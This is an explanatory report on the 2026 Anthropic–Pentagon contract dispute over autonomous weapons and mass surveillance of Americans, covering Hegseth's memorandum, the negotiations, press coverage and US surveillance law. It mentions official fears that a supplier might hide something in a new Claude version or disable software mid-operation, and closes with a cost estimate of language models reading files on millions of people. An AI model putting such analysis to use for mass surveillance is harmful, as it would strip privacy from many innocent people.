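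This left very little to negotiate for a supplier with its own limits. Hegseth's wording rules out any restriction that *may* limit a lawful use, even if it never has. The order covers "any" contract and doesn't distinguish new ones from old. Michael could hardly grant Anthropic an exception without contradicting Hegseth, his boss. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the clause would conflict with common acceptable-use policies and that they might need separate products for the military. Anthropic already had one, Claude Gov, but it still came with the two restrictions.

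Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Michael explained that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Thirty days is not long to adapt a model to classified work and test it. The deadline is also hard to reconcile with the government's later fear that Anthropic might hide something in a new version of Claude, since faster updates leave less time to inspect each version.

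The memorandum's most quoted line is Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to reliably do what people intend. One sensible reading is that no model is perfectly aligned, so a military that waited for one would wait forever while its adversaries went ahead. But the balance of risks surely depends on the use, and Hegseth did not distinguish between uses. A poorly aligned model that drafts job descriptions wastes time, while one that chooses targets could kill the wrong people. Eleven days later, two National Defense University researchers, Annett and Giordano (2026), warned in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the pressure to accelerate can reduce an institution's tolerance for "deep evaluation".

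In another provision, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the department's AI office 90 days to devise benchmarks for objectivity. Anthropic, which trains its model on written principles, could expect questions about them. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Michael described Claude's constitution as a plot to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

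Two less noticed provisions also weakened suppliers' position. Hegseth ordered that AI systems be built from parts the department can swap quickly, which would make it easier to drop a company that refused its terms. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Some rules on military AI are only department policy, so the board's power affects what "lawful" means in practice.

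### Hegseth's speech at SpaceX

Hegseth presented the strategy on January 12 at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas, where the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, introduced him. He announced that Grok, the model made by Musk's AI company xAI, would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil later that month, according to the Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) reported that he did so despite a global backlash over Grok, which had let users create sexualized images of people, including children, without their consent.

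Hegseth's best-known remark came in a passage on responsible AI. He rejected "equitable AI" and "social justice infusions", then defined responsible AI as AI that is truthful, secure and used within the laws governing the department. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The department, he said, would judge models on whether they were accurate, relevant and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

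Hegseth did not name Anthropic. A reader of the transcript alone might think he was complaining about political correctness, and the Pentagon's own news article, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez), framed the remark that way. *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he meant Anthropic, citing one anonymous person familiar with his thinking. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described the remark as a reference to the Anthropic talks, but she relied on news coverage, so her order may not be independent confirmation.

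Anthropic was probably the main target. Michael and Amodei had been emailing about the two restrictions for more than a month, and Hegseth's phrase about "constraints" nearly repeats the memorandum's sentence on usage policies. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Axios reported in February that the Pentagon was pushing four leading AI labs to accept "all lawful purposes".

### Should a company be able to add to the law?

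Michael's main argument was that no company should impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Congress passes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, he told reporters in February, so a company adding its own rules "is not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a similar case in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer, O’Neill, wrote that control over operations cannot rest with "a private permission structure".

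This argument is serious because voters cannot remove Dario Amodei as they can a president. Not every company would choose limits as narrow as Anthropic's. Another supplier might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan, for example, and American strategy would then depend partly on the opinions of software executives.

Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want," Amodei said in a CBS News interview (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The two restrictions applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could still use another company's model for the restricted purposes. Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court in May, saying the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

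Michael's appeal to Congress also supports his position less than he wanted, because Hegseth himself required suppliers to accept an any-lawful-use clause, and his memorandum cites no statute that told him to. Amodei agreed with Michael that Congress should eventually settle the matter, but argued that it moves too slowly and that somebody had to set limits in the meantime. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) objected to both sides' setting such rules by haggling.

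The America First Policy Institute later conceded part of Anthropic's reply. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but argued that it may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The disagreement is therefore about dependence, since a refusal matters much more when the military has no alternative ready to use.

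### Could a supplier interrupt an operation?

In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael says he realized how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic when the company asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. He wondered what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened for the next fight". He says he took this worry to Hegseth, and that it became a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership. Anthropic called its question routine. An unnamed defense official confirmed the dependence in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026), saying "we need them and we need them now".

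Michael's other example was a hypothetical in which the military has 90 seconds to stop incoming hypersonic missiles. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's side said this might qualify as an exception, but that he should call whenever he needed one. No commander could accept that arrangement. Anthropic has called his account "patently false". Michael gave a version of it in a court declaration to support his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond the usage policy, and even in Michael's account, the phone call was a way to relax a restriction.

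The Pentagon first made its demand in fall 2025, before the raid and apparently before the missile conversation, which Michael dates to December 4. Neither episode can therefore explain the original demand, though they may explain why officials became less willing to compromise.

Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, wrote that a supplier that can withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it would never sabotage anything. This argument doesn't depend on what Anthropic said or intended. Anthropic fitted the description because it could decline to supply the next version, even without control over the copies it had delivered.

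Buyers usually protect themselves against an unreliable supplier by adding a second, and Michael wanted several. "I need redundancy," he said on the podcast that Ma describes, adding that he wanted all of them on "the same exact terms". Identical terms make sense if one model may have to replace another during a fight, when nobody has time to check each model's restrictions. But redundancy also weakens the case for making Anthropic give in, because once the Pentagon had other models on its classified networks, it could use those for whatever Anthropic would not allow.

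### Would vague limits make soldiers hesitate?

A soldier or analyst who is unsure whether the contract allows a task may put it off or waste time asking. Michael said the negotiators worked through scenario after scenario until he protested that "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". In one scenario, hundreds of drones attack a base while its troops are asleep. There are too many for people to fight off, but an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception for that case.

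Michael had a good point but chose weak examples, which clearer drafting could have dealt with. Drones and missiles are machines, and a ban on attacking human targets without a human decision need not stop anyone from shooting them down. According to an Associated Press report in The Republic, Michael himself considered automated missile defense in space low-risk because the system is "just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

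Surveillance is harder to define. An analyst using purchased phone records to trace a foreign spy ring might also collect the records of thousands of Americans. The point at which that becomes "mass" surveillance is not obvious, and a cautious analyst might stop too early.

"Lawful" is not a precise term either. The law firm Thompson Hine pointed out in *Government increases compliance obligations for contractors providing or using AI* that a parallel clause for civilian contracts gives the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" without defining the phrase. Someone has to interpret unclear cases under either kind of contract. Pentagon lawyers do this under an any-lawful-use clause, while Anthropic also has a say under its own restrictions. Amodei complained to CBS News that one Pentagon draft appeared to accept his terms but included language such as "if the Pentagon deems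 it appropriate". That wording would let the department decide when the restrictions applied.

### Is Claude like an aircraft?

Amodei's CBS interviewer raised a common objection, that Boeing builds military aircraft but doesn't tell the military what to do with them. Arms makers don't write the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. Michael thought an AI company should behave the same way. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, he said he wanted guardrails "tuned for our use cases", as long as those uses were lawful. This complaint was not confined to Trump's appointees. Albergotti noted that Mieke Eoyang, a former Biden administration official, had also observed that civilian guardrails against violence conflict with the Pentagon's job of planning for lethal force.

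Software companies, however, routinely attach conditions to a license. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says that many commercial AI providers restrict use through their terms, as OpenAI did with its Pentagon award. Aircraft makers also set limits on how much a plane can carry and how fast it can safely fly.

Amodei defended the weapons restriction in much the same way. He told CBS that a general understands aircraft, but that AI is new and changing quickly, and Anthropic is "a good judge of what our models can do reliably". In a January 15 email, he told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop she hoped Anthropic had asked about the Maduro raid to help the military use a technology that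 "fails in unpredictable ways".

The comparison works less well for surveillance. Boeing may warn that a wing will break, but it doesn't forbid flights over a particular country. Anthropic did have a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and knowing how a model fails gives its maker no special authority on morals. Even on weapons, Anthropic knows only part of what matters. It can estimate how often Claude misidentifies a vehicle, but the Pentagon knows more about the consequences of firing too late.

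### If the law already sets limits, why add more?

The Pentagon also argued that the restrictions were unnecessary. Michael pointed to "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and years of department regulations on autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive.

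If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by making a written promise. Michael refused on principle. "At some level, you have to trust your military," he said in an interview quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. He would not sign away the country's ability to defend itself "in writing to a company" when China was developing its own military AI. That is a coherent reason to keep autonomous weapons available, since the department might one day need them, but a poor reason to avoid ruling out something that its own spokesman called illegal.

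The two sides also meant different things by surveillance. Amodei's example was bulk analysis of purchased data, which he believes is legal. When Pirate Wires raised this with Michael, he asked why AI companies could buy databases and scrape the internet if he could not. Pirate Wires also reported that the department uses commercial data to tune its AI systems and build intelligence profiles. That reporting suggests the argument over purchased data was more than theoretical, though it is not evidence that the Pentagon was spying on Americans en masse.

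An any-lawful-use clause would also have left the Pentagon largely to interpret "lawful" for itself. Its lawyers decide first what a statute allows, and a classified program may never come before a judge. The department can also rewrite its own policies. In the memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive rules that had no basis in statute. Days later, Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether some earlier prohibitions on AI uses still applied under Trump. As Michael's argument about democracy implies, Congress can overrule the department if the department reads the law too generously, but someone in Congress would first have to learn what a classified program was doing.

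## How did the talks reach a standstill in January 2026?

The talks stalled because the Pentagon would accept no restrictions and Anthropic would not give up its last two. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other terms, so by January the disagreement was narrow. But the company was quarreling with the Trump administration about AI regulation and chip exports, and the Pentagon had grown more suspicious of it because it had reportedly asked a question about a military raid.

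### From 25 pages of limits to two

Anthropic says the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The platform opened in December with a version of Google's Gemini instead of Claude.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, thought the existing terms were absurd for a military customer. He told Pirate Wires that such a contract belonged with "GEICO Insurance, not with the Department of War". His main example was the ban on using Claude to plan strikes. This objection was reasonable, because planning strikes is routine work for a military staff and the ban made Claude much less useful for military planning.

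The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave way on most of this and in the end held out only for the two restrictions. According to a person familiar with the matter, quoted in NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, contract changes in December would have let the military use Anthropic's systems widely for cyber and missile defense.

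The negotiators describe the talks differently. Michael described "three months of knockdown, drag-out negotiations", much of which he spent explaining what the department does. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the talks had been "cordial and amicable". *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary that openly favors Anthropic but reproduces much of the sworn testimony, quotes Judge Lin noting in March that Michael did not dispute Heck's description. Michael did complain on social media that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of four months of talks. Both descriptions could be accurate, since talks can be polite and still exhausting.

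### What did Amodei say about missiles?

At a meeting in early December, Michael put his hypothetical missile attack to Amodei, and the answer became one of the Pentagon's main grievances.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two incompatible accounts of the exchange. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during an attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company offered to exempt missile defense from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman said "every iteration" of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defense.

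The government's account has also varied. A defense official gave another version in a Washington Post article, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), and Michael has given at least three versions.

| Who gave the account | When the exchange took place | The scenario | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
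| People familiar with the administration, to Albergotti | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| A defense official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January | An intercontinental ballistic missile | Call, and the two sides would work it out |
| Michael, to Pirate Wires | No date | A hypersonic barrage, with 90 seconds to act | Perhaps an exception, but call each time |
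| Michael, on social media in March | No date | A missile attack that would kill millions | Amodei would consider an exception |
| Michael, under oath | December 7 in one declaration, December 4 in another | None | Call in real time for an exception to a restriction |
| Sources familiar with Anthropic's view, to Albergotti | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | An exemption for missile defense |

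The conflicting dates may be mistakes, and the defense official may have confused two meetings. The change in Michael's account under oath is more important. In his declaration, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, he kept the telephone call but left out the missiles, the detail that had made the story so damaging.

Anthropic's version is more likely to be right about missile defense. If NBC News' source is correct, that month's contract changes included the exemption, and a draft is better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation. But Michael probably did not invent the phone call. He swore to it and said 20 people in the room could confirm it (on social media he counted 15 witnesses). Amodei may have offered to exempt missile defense and suggested calling about unforeseen cases, and Michael may then have combined the two answers.

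An exemption for missile defense would not have satisfied Michael. In an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. Software that picks out a real warhead from decoys and fires at it does much the same job as software that targets a truck. Michael also had weapons in mind that defensive exemptions would not cover. The Republic reported that he saw Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to giving more autonomy to armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles, which he thought the military needed to keep up with China.

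### The question about the Maduro raid

In January, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in an operation that included air strikes or other physical attacks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that the military used Claude during the raid, and Albergotti's sources said it did so through Palantir. Nobody seems to have explained publicly what Claude did. It could have summarized intercepted messages or done something much closer to the fighting.

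The Pentagon does not appear to have broken the usage policy, whatever the task was. Michael himself swore that Anthropic's terms permitted Claude's use in a "sensitive military operation abroad". He did not name the operation, but he almost certainly meant the one in Venezuela.

The Wall Street Journal first reported that a senior Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude. Albergotti's sources said the executive's apparent disapproval alarmed a senior figure at Palantir, who told the Pentagon.

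Michael gave a much stronger version to Pirate Wires in March. He accused Anthropic of "trying to get classified information" and of implying that it might withdraw its software, or add a guardrail to prevent an operation it disliked. He called this the real "trigger point" in the talks. Anthropic said the account was false. Its spokesperson said the company had not raised concerns with any industry partner outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

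In Michael's milder sworn account, an Anthropic executive "questioned the propriety" of potentially using the company's software in the operation, which made the Pentagon worry that Anthropic might make the software stop working. In this version, the executive makes no threat, even an implied one, and the idea of a shutdown comes from the Pentagon.

Someone at Anthropic probably asked Palantir about the raid, since the company disputes what the conversation meant more than whether it happened. It is still unclear whether the question expressed any disapproval. The Pentagon heard about it secondhand, and Lin's March ruling identifies the person only as an unnamed executive. Anthropic cannot see what the military does with Claude on classified systems, so it had few ways besides asking to check whether the military was keeping to the contract, though even a mild question about a secret operation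 can look like prying.

### Amodei's email of January 15

The Next Web reports that the talks soured in January, when Michael wrote to Amodei after weeks of silence. Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", which suggests that he expected Anthropic to offer a new position, but Amodei restated the old one.

That reply may be the long email Amodei sent on January 15, which Lin's August order describes. In it he explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that he offered them with "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise, and that Anthropic was "not second-guessing" how the Pentagon ran its operations. He said the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its own models. Elsewhere in the correspondence he argued, as he later did in public, that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

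Amodei's message was conciliatory, but it came too late to persuade Michael, if it ever could have. In it, Amodei explained why two exceptions made technical sense. Six days earlier, Michael's boss, Hegseth, had ruled out exceptions by signing the order requiring an any-lawful-use clause.

Michael eventually told Amodei that the guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei had presented the weapons restriction as an engineering matter, which left room for tests, exemptions and a review when the models improved. Michael's appeal to principles showed that he was treating both restrictions as a question of who was in charge, which no test result could settle.

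### Quarrels outside the talks

Anthropic had been on poor terms with the Trump administration since 2025, when it lobbied against a provision in the "Big Beautiful Bill" that would have overridden state regulation of AI. Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal* traces the whole conflict to this disagreement. By September, the company's limits on law enforcement use of its AI had also annoyed the White House, and that month Amodei criticized Trump's approach to semiconductor exports, according to the Wikipedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*.

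In October David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of pursuing "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit one's own company. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company later promoted an AI safety bill in California while the White House was preparing an executive order against restrictive state laws. In January, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, Amodei said that letting American AI chips go to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

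Anthropic tried to improve relations. It spent $3.1 million on lobbying in Washington and hired a former senior aide to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Two anonymous sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Anthropic had also explored an investment from 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, and that the firm declined. But Anthropic had also hired several former Biden officials, which probably did not help.

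The administration repeatedly condemned AI safeguards as "woke AI", according to Angelo (2026) in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*. In his January speech, Hegseth promised that the department's AI "will not be woke". The label fits the two restrictions badly. Many conservatives object to mass government surveillance of Americans, and the case against weapons that pick their own targets rested mostly on the risk of killing the wrong people, including American troops.

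PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company’s AI tech* noted that by early 2026 Hegseth was highlighting only xAI and Google among the Pentagon's four main AI suppliers. He was leaving out OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so the omission was not necessarily a snub to Anthropic.

Amodei added to the friction in the last week of January by publishing a long essay on the dangers of AI. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defense except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called for "bright red lines" against abuses within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". His concerns included surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Pentagon officials could see the connection to the contract without his mentioning it. The essay later took up 88 pages of the record the government compiled to justify calling Anthropic a supply-chain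 risk.

The same month, US citizens protesting immigration enforcement in Minneapolis died in shootings. Amodei and other Anthropic co-founders criticized the shootings, and Amodei called the events a "horror" in a post on X. Reuters reported that the deaths deepened concern among some people in Silicon Valley about the government using their tools for violence. Immigration enforcement is not the Pentagon's job, and there is no sign that the shootings changed either side's position in the talks, but they may have made worries about government power feel more immediate to Anthropic's staff.

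Steven Feldstein, who researches the use of AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". An anonymous source said that Republicans were looking for a way to get rid of Anthropic "once and for all". Politics cannot easily explain the original demand, because the Pentagon was asking OpenAI, Google and xAI for the same thing. By mid-February one of the three had agreed and the other two had shown some flexibility, an administration official told Axios, as summarized by Ha (2026) in *Anthropic and the Pentagon are reportedly arguing over Claude usage*. Politics more plausibly affected how officials interpreted Anthropic's refusal, since they might have seen the same two limits as caution if they had come from a company they liked.

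The Next Web reported that Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. That is a reason to be careful with his account, though it does not explain why he wanted xAI to accept the same clause.

### What reporters found out in January

Semafor published the first report on January 16, the day after Amodei's email. In it, Albergotti cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said tension had built up in recent weeks. Anthropic felt responsible for making sure that nobody pushed its models beyond their abilities, especially where people might die. Some of its staff feared that the military would trust the models too much, too soon. An administration official replied that the company's wish to control specific military uses went too far. Anthropic declined to comment. The report covered the weapons half of the dispute fairly well but did not mention domestic surveillance by the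 Pentagon. The Wall Street Journal also reported that month that the two sides disagreed significantly.

Reuters published the fullest account, *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say*, on January 29. Three people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon and Anthropic were at odds over safeguards that would stop the government from using the company's technology to target weapons autonomously or conduct domestic surveillance. Six people, speaking on condition of anonymity, said the talks were at a standstill. Reuters did not say whether the three were among the six, or which side any of them came from.

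Reuters's sources also described each side's argument. Anthropic's representatives had told officials they were concerned about spying on Americans and about weapons targeting without enough human oversight. Pentagon officials, in line with Hegseth's January 9 memorandum, argued that they should be able to use commercial AI regardless of a company's policies, as long as they obeyed American law. On the record, Anthropic said the government used its AI extensively for national security and that it was "in productive discussions with the Department of War" about continuing that work. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

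Most of this has held up. The emails and declarations confirm that the two sides were stuck on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon's reported argument closely matches Hegseth's text. Reuters' phrase "domestic surveillance" was too broad, since the contract banned only mass surveillance of Americans. Reuters also described the talks as "under a contract worth up to $200 million", but the demand came up in separate negotiations over GenAI.mil.

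"Standstill" was accurate for the two restrictions but not for the negotiation as a whole, because Michael and Amodei kept writing to each other until March 4. On February 15, in a thread with the subject line "Thank you for the meeting and next steps", Amodei told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent may have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Anthropic was generous in calling the talks "productive", but it was not hiding a collapse.

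Reuters' readers could not have known how much Anthropic had already conceded, so the company would have looked like a supplier resisting its customer on every point. The January reports also did not include the December exchange about missiles or the question to Palantir, which both became public in February.

Michael suspects that Anthropic was behind the leaks. He told Pirate Wires that they looked like an "info op", meant to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who dislike Trump. He found it suspicious that the stories concentrated on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the negotiators had discussed much else. But these were the only two restrictions Anthropic had refused to drop, so an honest account of the deadlock would also have concentrated on them.

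Anthropic, or people close to it, may well have talked to reporters, and people on the government's side certainly did. Albergotti's January story relied on a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking, a defense official speaking on background and an unnamed administration official. Michael and Amodei both complained in their emails of "noise" in the press, and Amodei objected to public remarks by "senior administration officials". Each man had reason to think that the other's colleagues were using the press to negotiate.

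### Why neither side moved

Michael had little freedom to compromise after January 9, and he probably didn't want it. According to CBS News, he argued at an event in February that the military might get used to a company's model and then be "prevented from using it" in an urgent situation. An unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." People who thought this way saw a danger in having to ask a company for permission at all, so two restrictions were not much better to them than twenty.

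Anthropic treated the last two safeguards differently from the rest, saying that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei's stance had won support from his employees, and The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that it could help him recruit idealistic engineers ahead of an expected stock market listing. These benefits don't make the principle insincere, but they mean that yielding would have weakened Amodei's standing inside his own company.

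Neither side trusted the other to behave well in cases the contract did not cover. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw AI weapons policy in the Biden administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would be a reliable vendor, while Anthropic worried about misuse. Better wording could reduce the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide the unclear cases.

Neither side was also under much pressure to settle quickly. The military was still using Claude, a model it liked, through Palantir under the old terms, which included Anthropic's two restrictions. Hegseth's memorandum gave the department until July to put the new clause into its contracts. Both sides waited through January, until Hegseth set a much shorter deadline in February.

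## Would existing law have prevented mass surveillance of Americans?

Existing law would have prevented some forms of mass surveillance, but probably not the one that worried Amodei most. The Pentagon generally needs a court order to wiretap a person inside the United States, but it does not clearly need one to buy records about millions of Americans and have Claude combine them. A contract clause allowing any lawful use could therefore have allowed this.

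### What the law forbids

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, so the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search someone's home, phone or messages. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police also generally need a warrant to demand records of a customer's past movements from a phone company.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs domestic wiretapping for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government generally has to identify or describe its target and show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. No agency could meet that standard for everyone in a city, so FISA is a real barrier to mass wiretapping.

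Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, was much looser. It let agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Instead, the court reviewed the procedures for the whole program and could approve them for up to a year at a time. Michigan Public (2026) reported that agencies used Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. Agencies could not target Americans, but they could obtain an American's messages to a foreign target.

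Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Collection continued because a transition rule keeps existing court orders in force. Those orders last until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally need a separate order for each target. "Any lawful use" would then cover a little less than it did in January 2026, even if no contract changed.

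Executive orders could come to govern more surveillance. On June 6, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft one, "if necessary", to make up for the lapse. Presidents already regulate much intelligence work this way. Executive Order 12333, signed by Ronald Reagan in 1981, governs collection that FISA does not cover. It lets agencies collect information about US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, only for certain purposes and under procedures that the attorney general approves. Hegseth therefore cannot rewrite the Pentagon's procedures alone, but a president can change the order without Congress's approval.

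Under a 2016 Pentagon manual, the department's intelligence staff need an authorized mission to collect information about US persons, so an analyst could not lawfully look up a neighbor out of curiosity. The manual also limits how staff may keep, search and share what they collect. But they may collect "publicly available" information when their mission calls for it, and the manual defines that term to include information the public can buy.

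The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law, for example by making arrests, unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The act has much less effect on an intelligence analyst searching a database for foreign threats. Another statute allows the military to give police relevant information it collects during normal operations.

### What agencies can get without a warrant

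Commercial data is probably the largest gap. Phone apps and websites collect people's locations and browsing histories, and brokers sell this data. *Carpenter* concerned records that the government demands from a company, and agencies interpret it as not covering records they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency, another part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden this in 2021.

These purchases are well documented. FBI Director Kash Patel admitted in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial data, including location data, according to *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans Data*, from Representative Davidson's office. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to tighten oversight of commercial data in intelligence operations* reported that airlines sold the government more than five billion ticket records through a data broker they own. The advocacy group Demand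 Progress has said that Pentagon components bought location data from Muslim prayer apps and dating apps. Amodei's example therefore began with something agencies already do, though none of this proves that the Pentagon was watching the whole population.

Agencies can also read public posts. Many people post under false names, which protects them mainly because identifying them takes work. A language model can compare an anonymous account with other public information and suggest who runs it.

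Agencies also collect Americans' messages incidentally, when an American communicates with a foreign target. The government can then search those messages for a particular American's name or email address. Courts disagree about whether that search needs a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a 2019 appeals court opinion and a December 2024 ruling by a federal district judge in New York supported the idea, while the special surveillance court has rejected it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, warned in a briefing paper, EPIC (2026), that the government now wants to use AI on both purchased data and Section 702 data.

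Amodei's main concern was what an agency could learn by combining such records. If it linked phone location data showing someone at a mosque every Friday with their subscription to a political magazine and a series of visits to a cancer clinic, it could infer their likely religion, politics and health. In *Riley v. California* (2014), which concerned searches of phones after an arrest, the Supreme Court recognized that phone data can be used to reconstruct a person's private life. But no general rule requires an agency to get a warrant before combining records it already holds lawfully.

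### Did AI change the problem?

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI had greatly expanded what the government could learn by watching Americans, and that the law had not kept up. The argument is mostly about labor. An agency could always buy more records than its analysts had time to read, so most people had some privacy even where the law did not protect it.

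Suppose an agency holds a file on each of one million people, and each file contains 10,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure text), or roughly 7,500 words. Suppose also that an analyst skims each file in ten minutes. The table assumes that each analyst works 2,080 hours and costs $100,000 per year, and it uses two possible prices for the model.

| | Human analysts | Language model |
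|---|---|---|
| One file | 10 minutes | 10,000 tokens |
| One million files | About 167,000 hours, or 80 working years | 10 billion tokens |
| Cost | About $8 million | $10,000 at $1 per million tokens; $100,000 at $10 per million |

The model's cost covers only reading the files. Buying the data, organizing it into files and summarizing each one would add to it. Even so, the model is dozens or hundreds of times cheaper than analysts, and an agency can run many copies at once. If one copy took a minute per file, a thousand copies would read a million files in about 17 hours. Analysts would need about 27,000 working years to read a file on each of the country's roughly 340 million people. Having the model read them would cost between $3.4 million and $34 million at the same prices, which is not much for the Pentagon.

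Governments conducted mass surveillance before language models existed, which qualifies Anthropic's argument. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the program in 2015, and ordinary software could trace who had called whom. Language models matter more for work that used to require a human reader, such as judging what someone believes from years of messages. Amodei had this in mind when he wrote in his January essay that a powerful AI could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow", a passage quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*.

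The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the million people, 10,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that models can miss context and nuance, especially in languages other than English, and so misidentify people as threats. An agency that has to check 10,000 false leads might decide that the search isn't worth running, or it might run the search and not check the leads.

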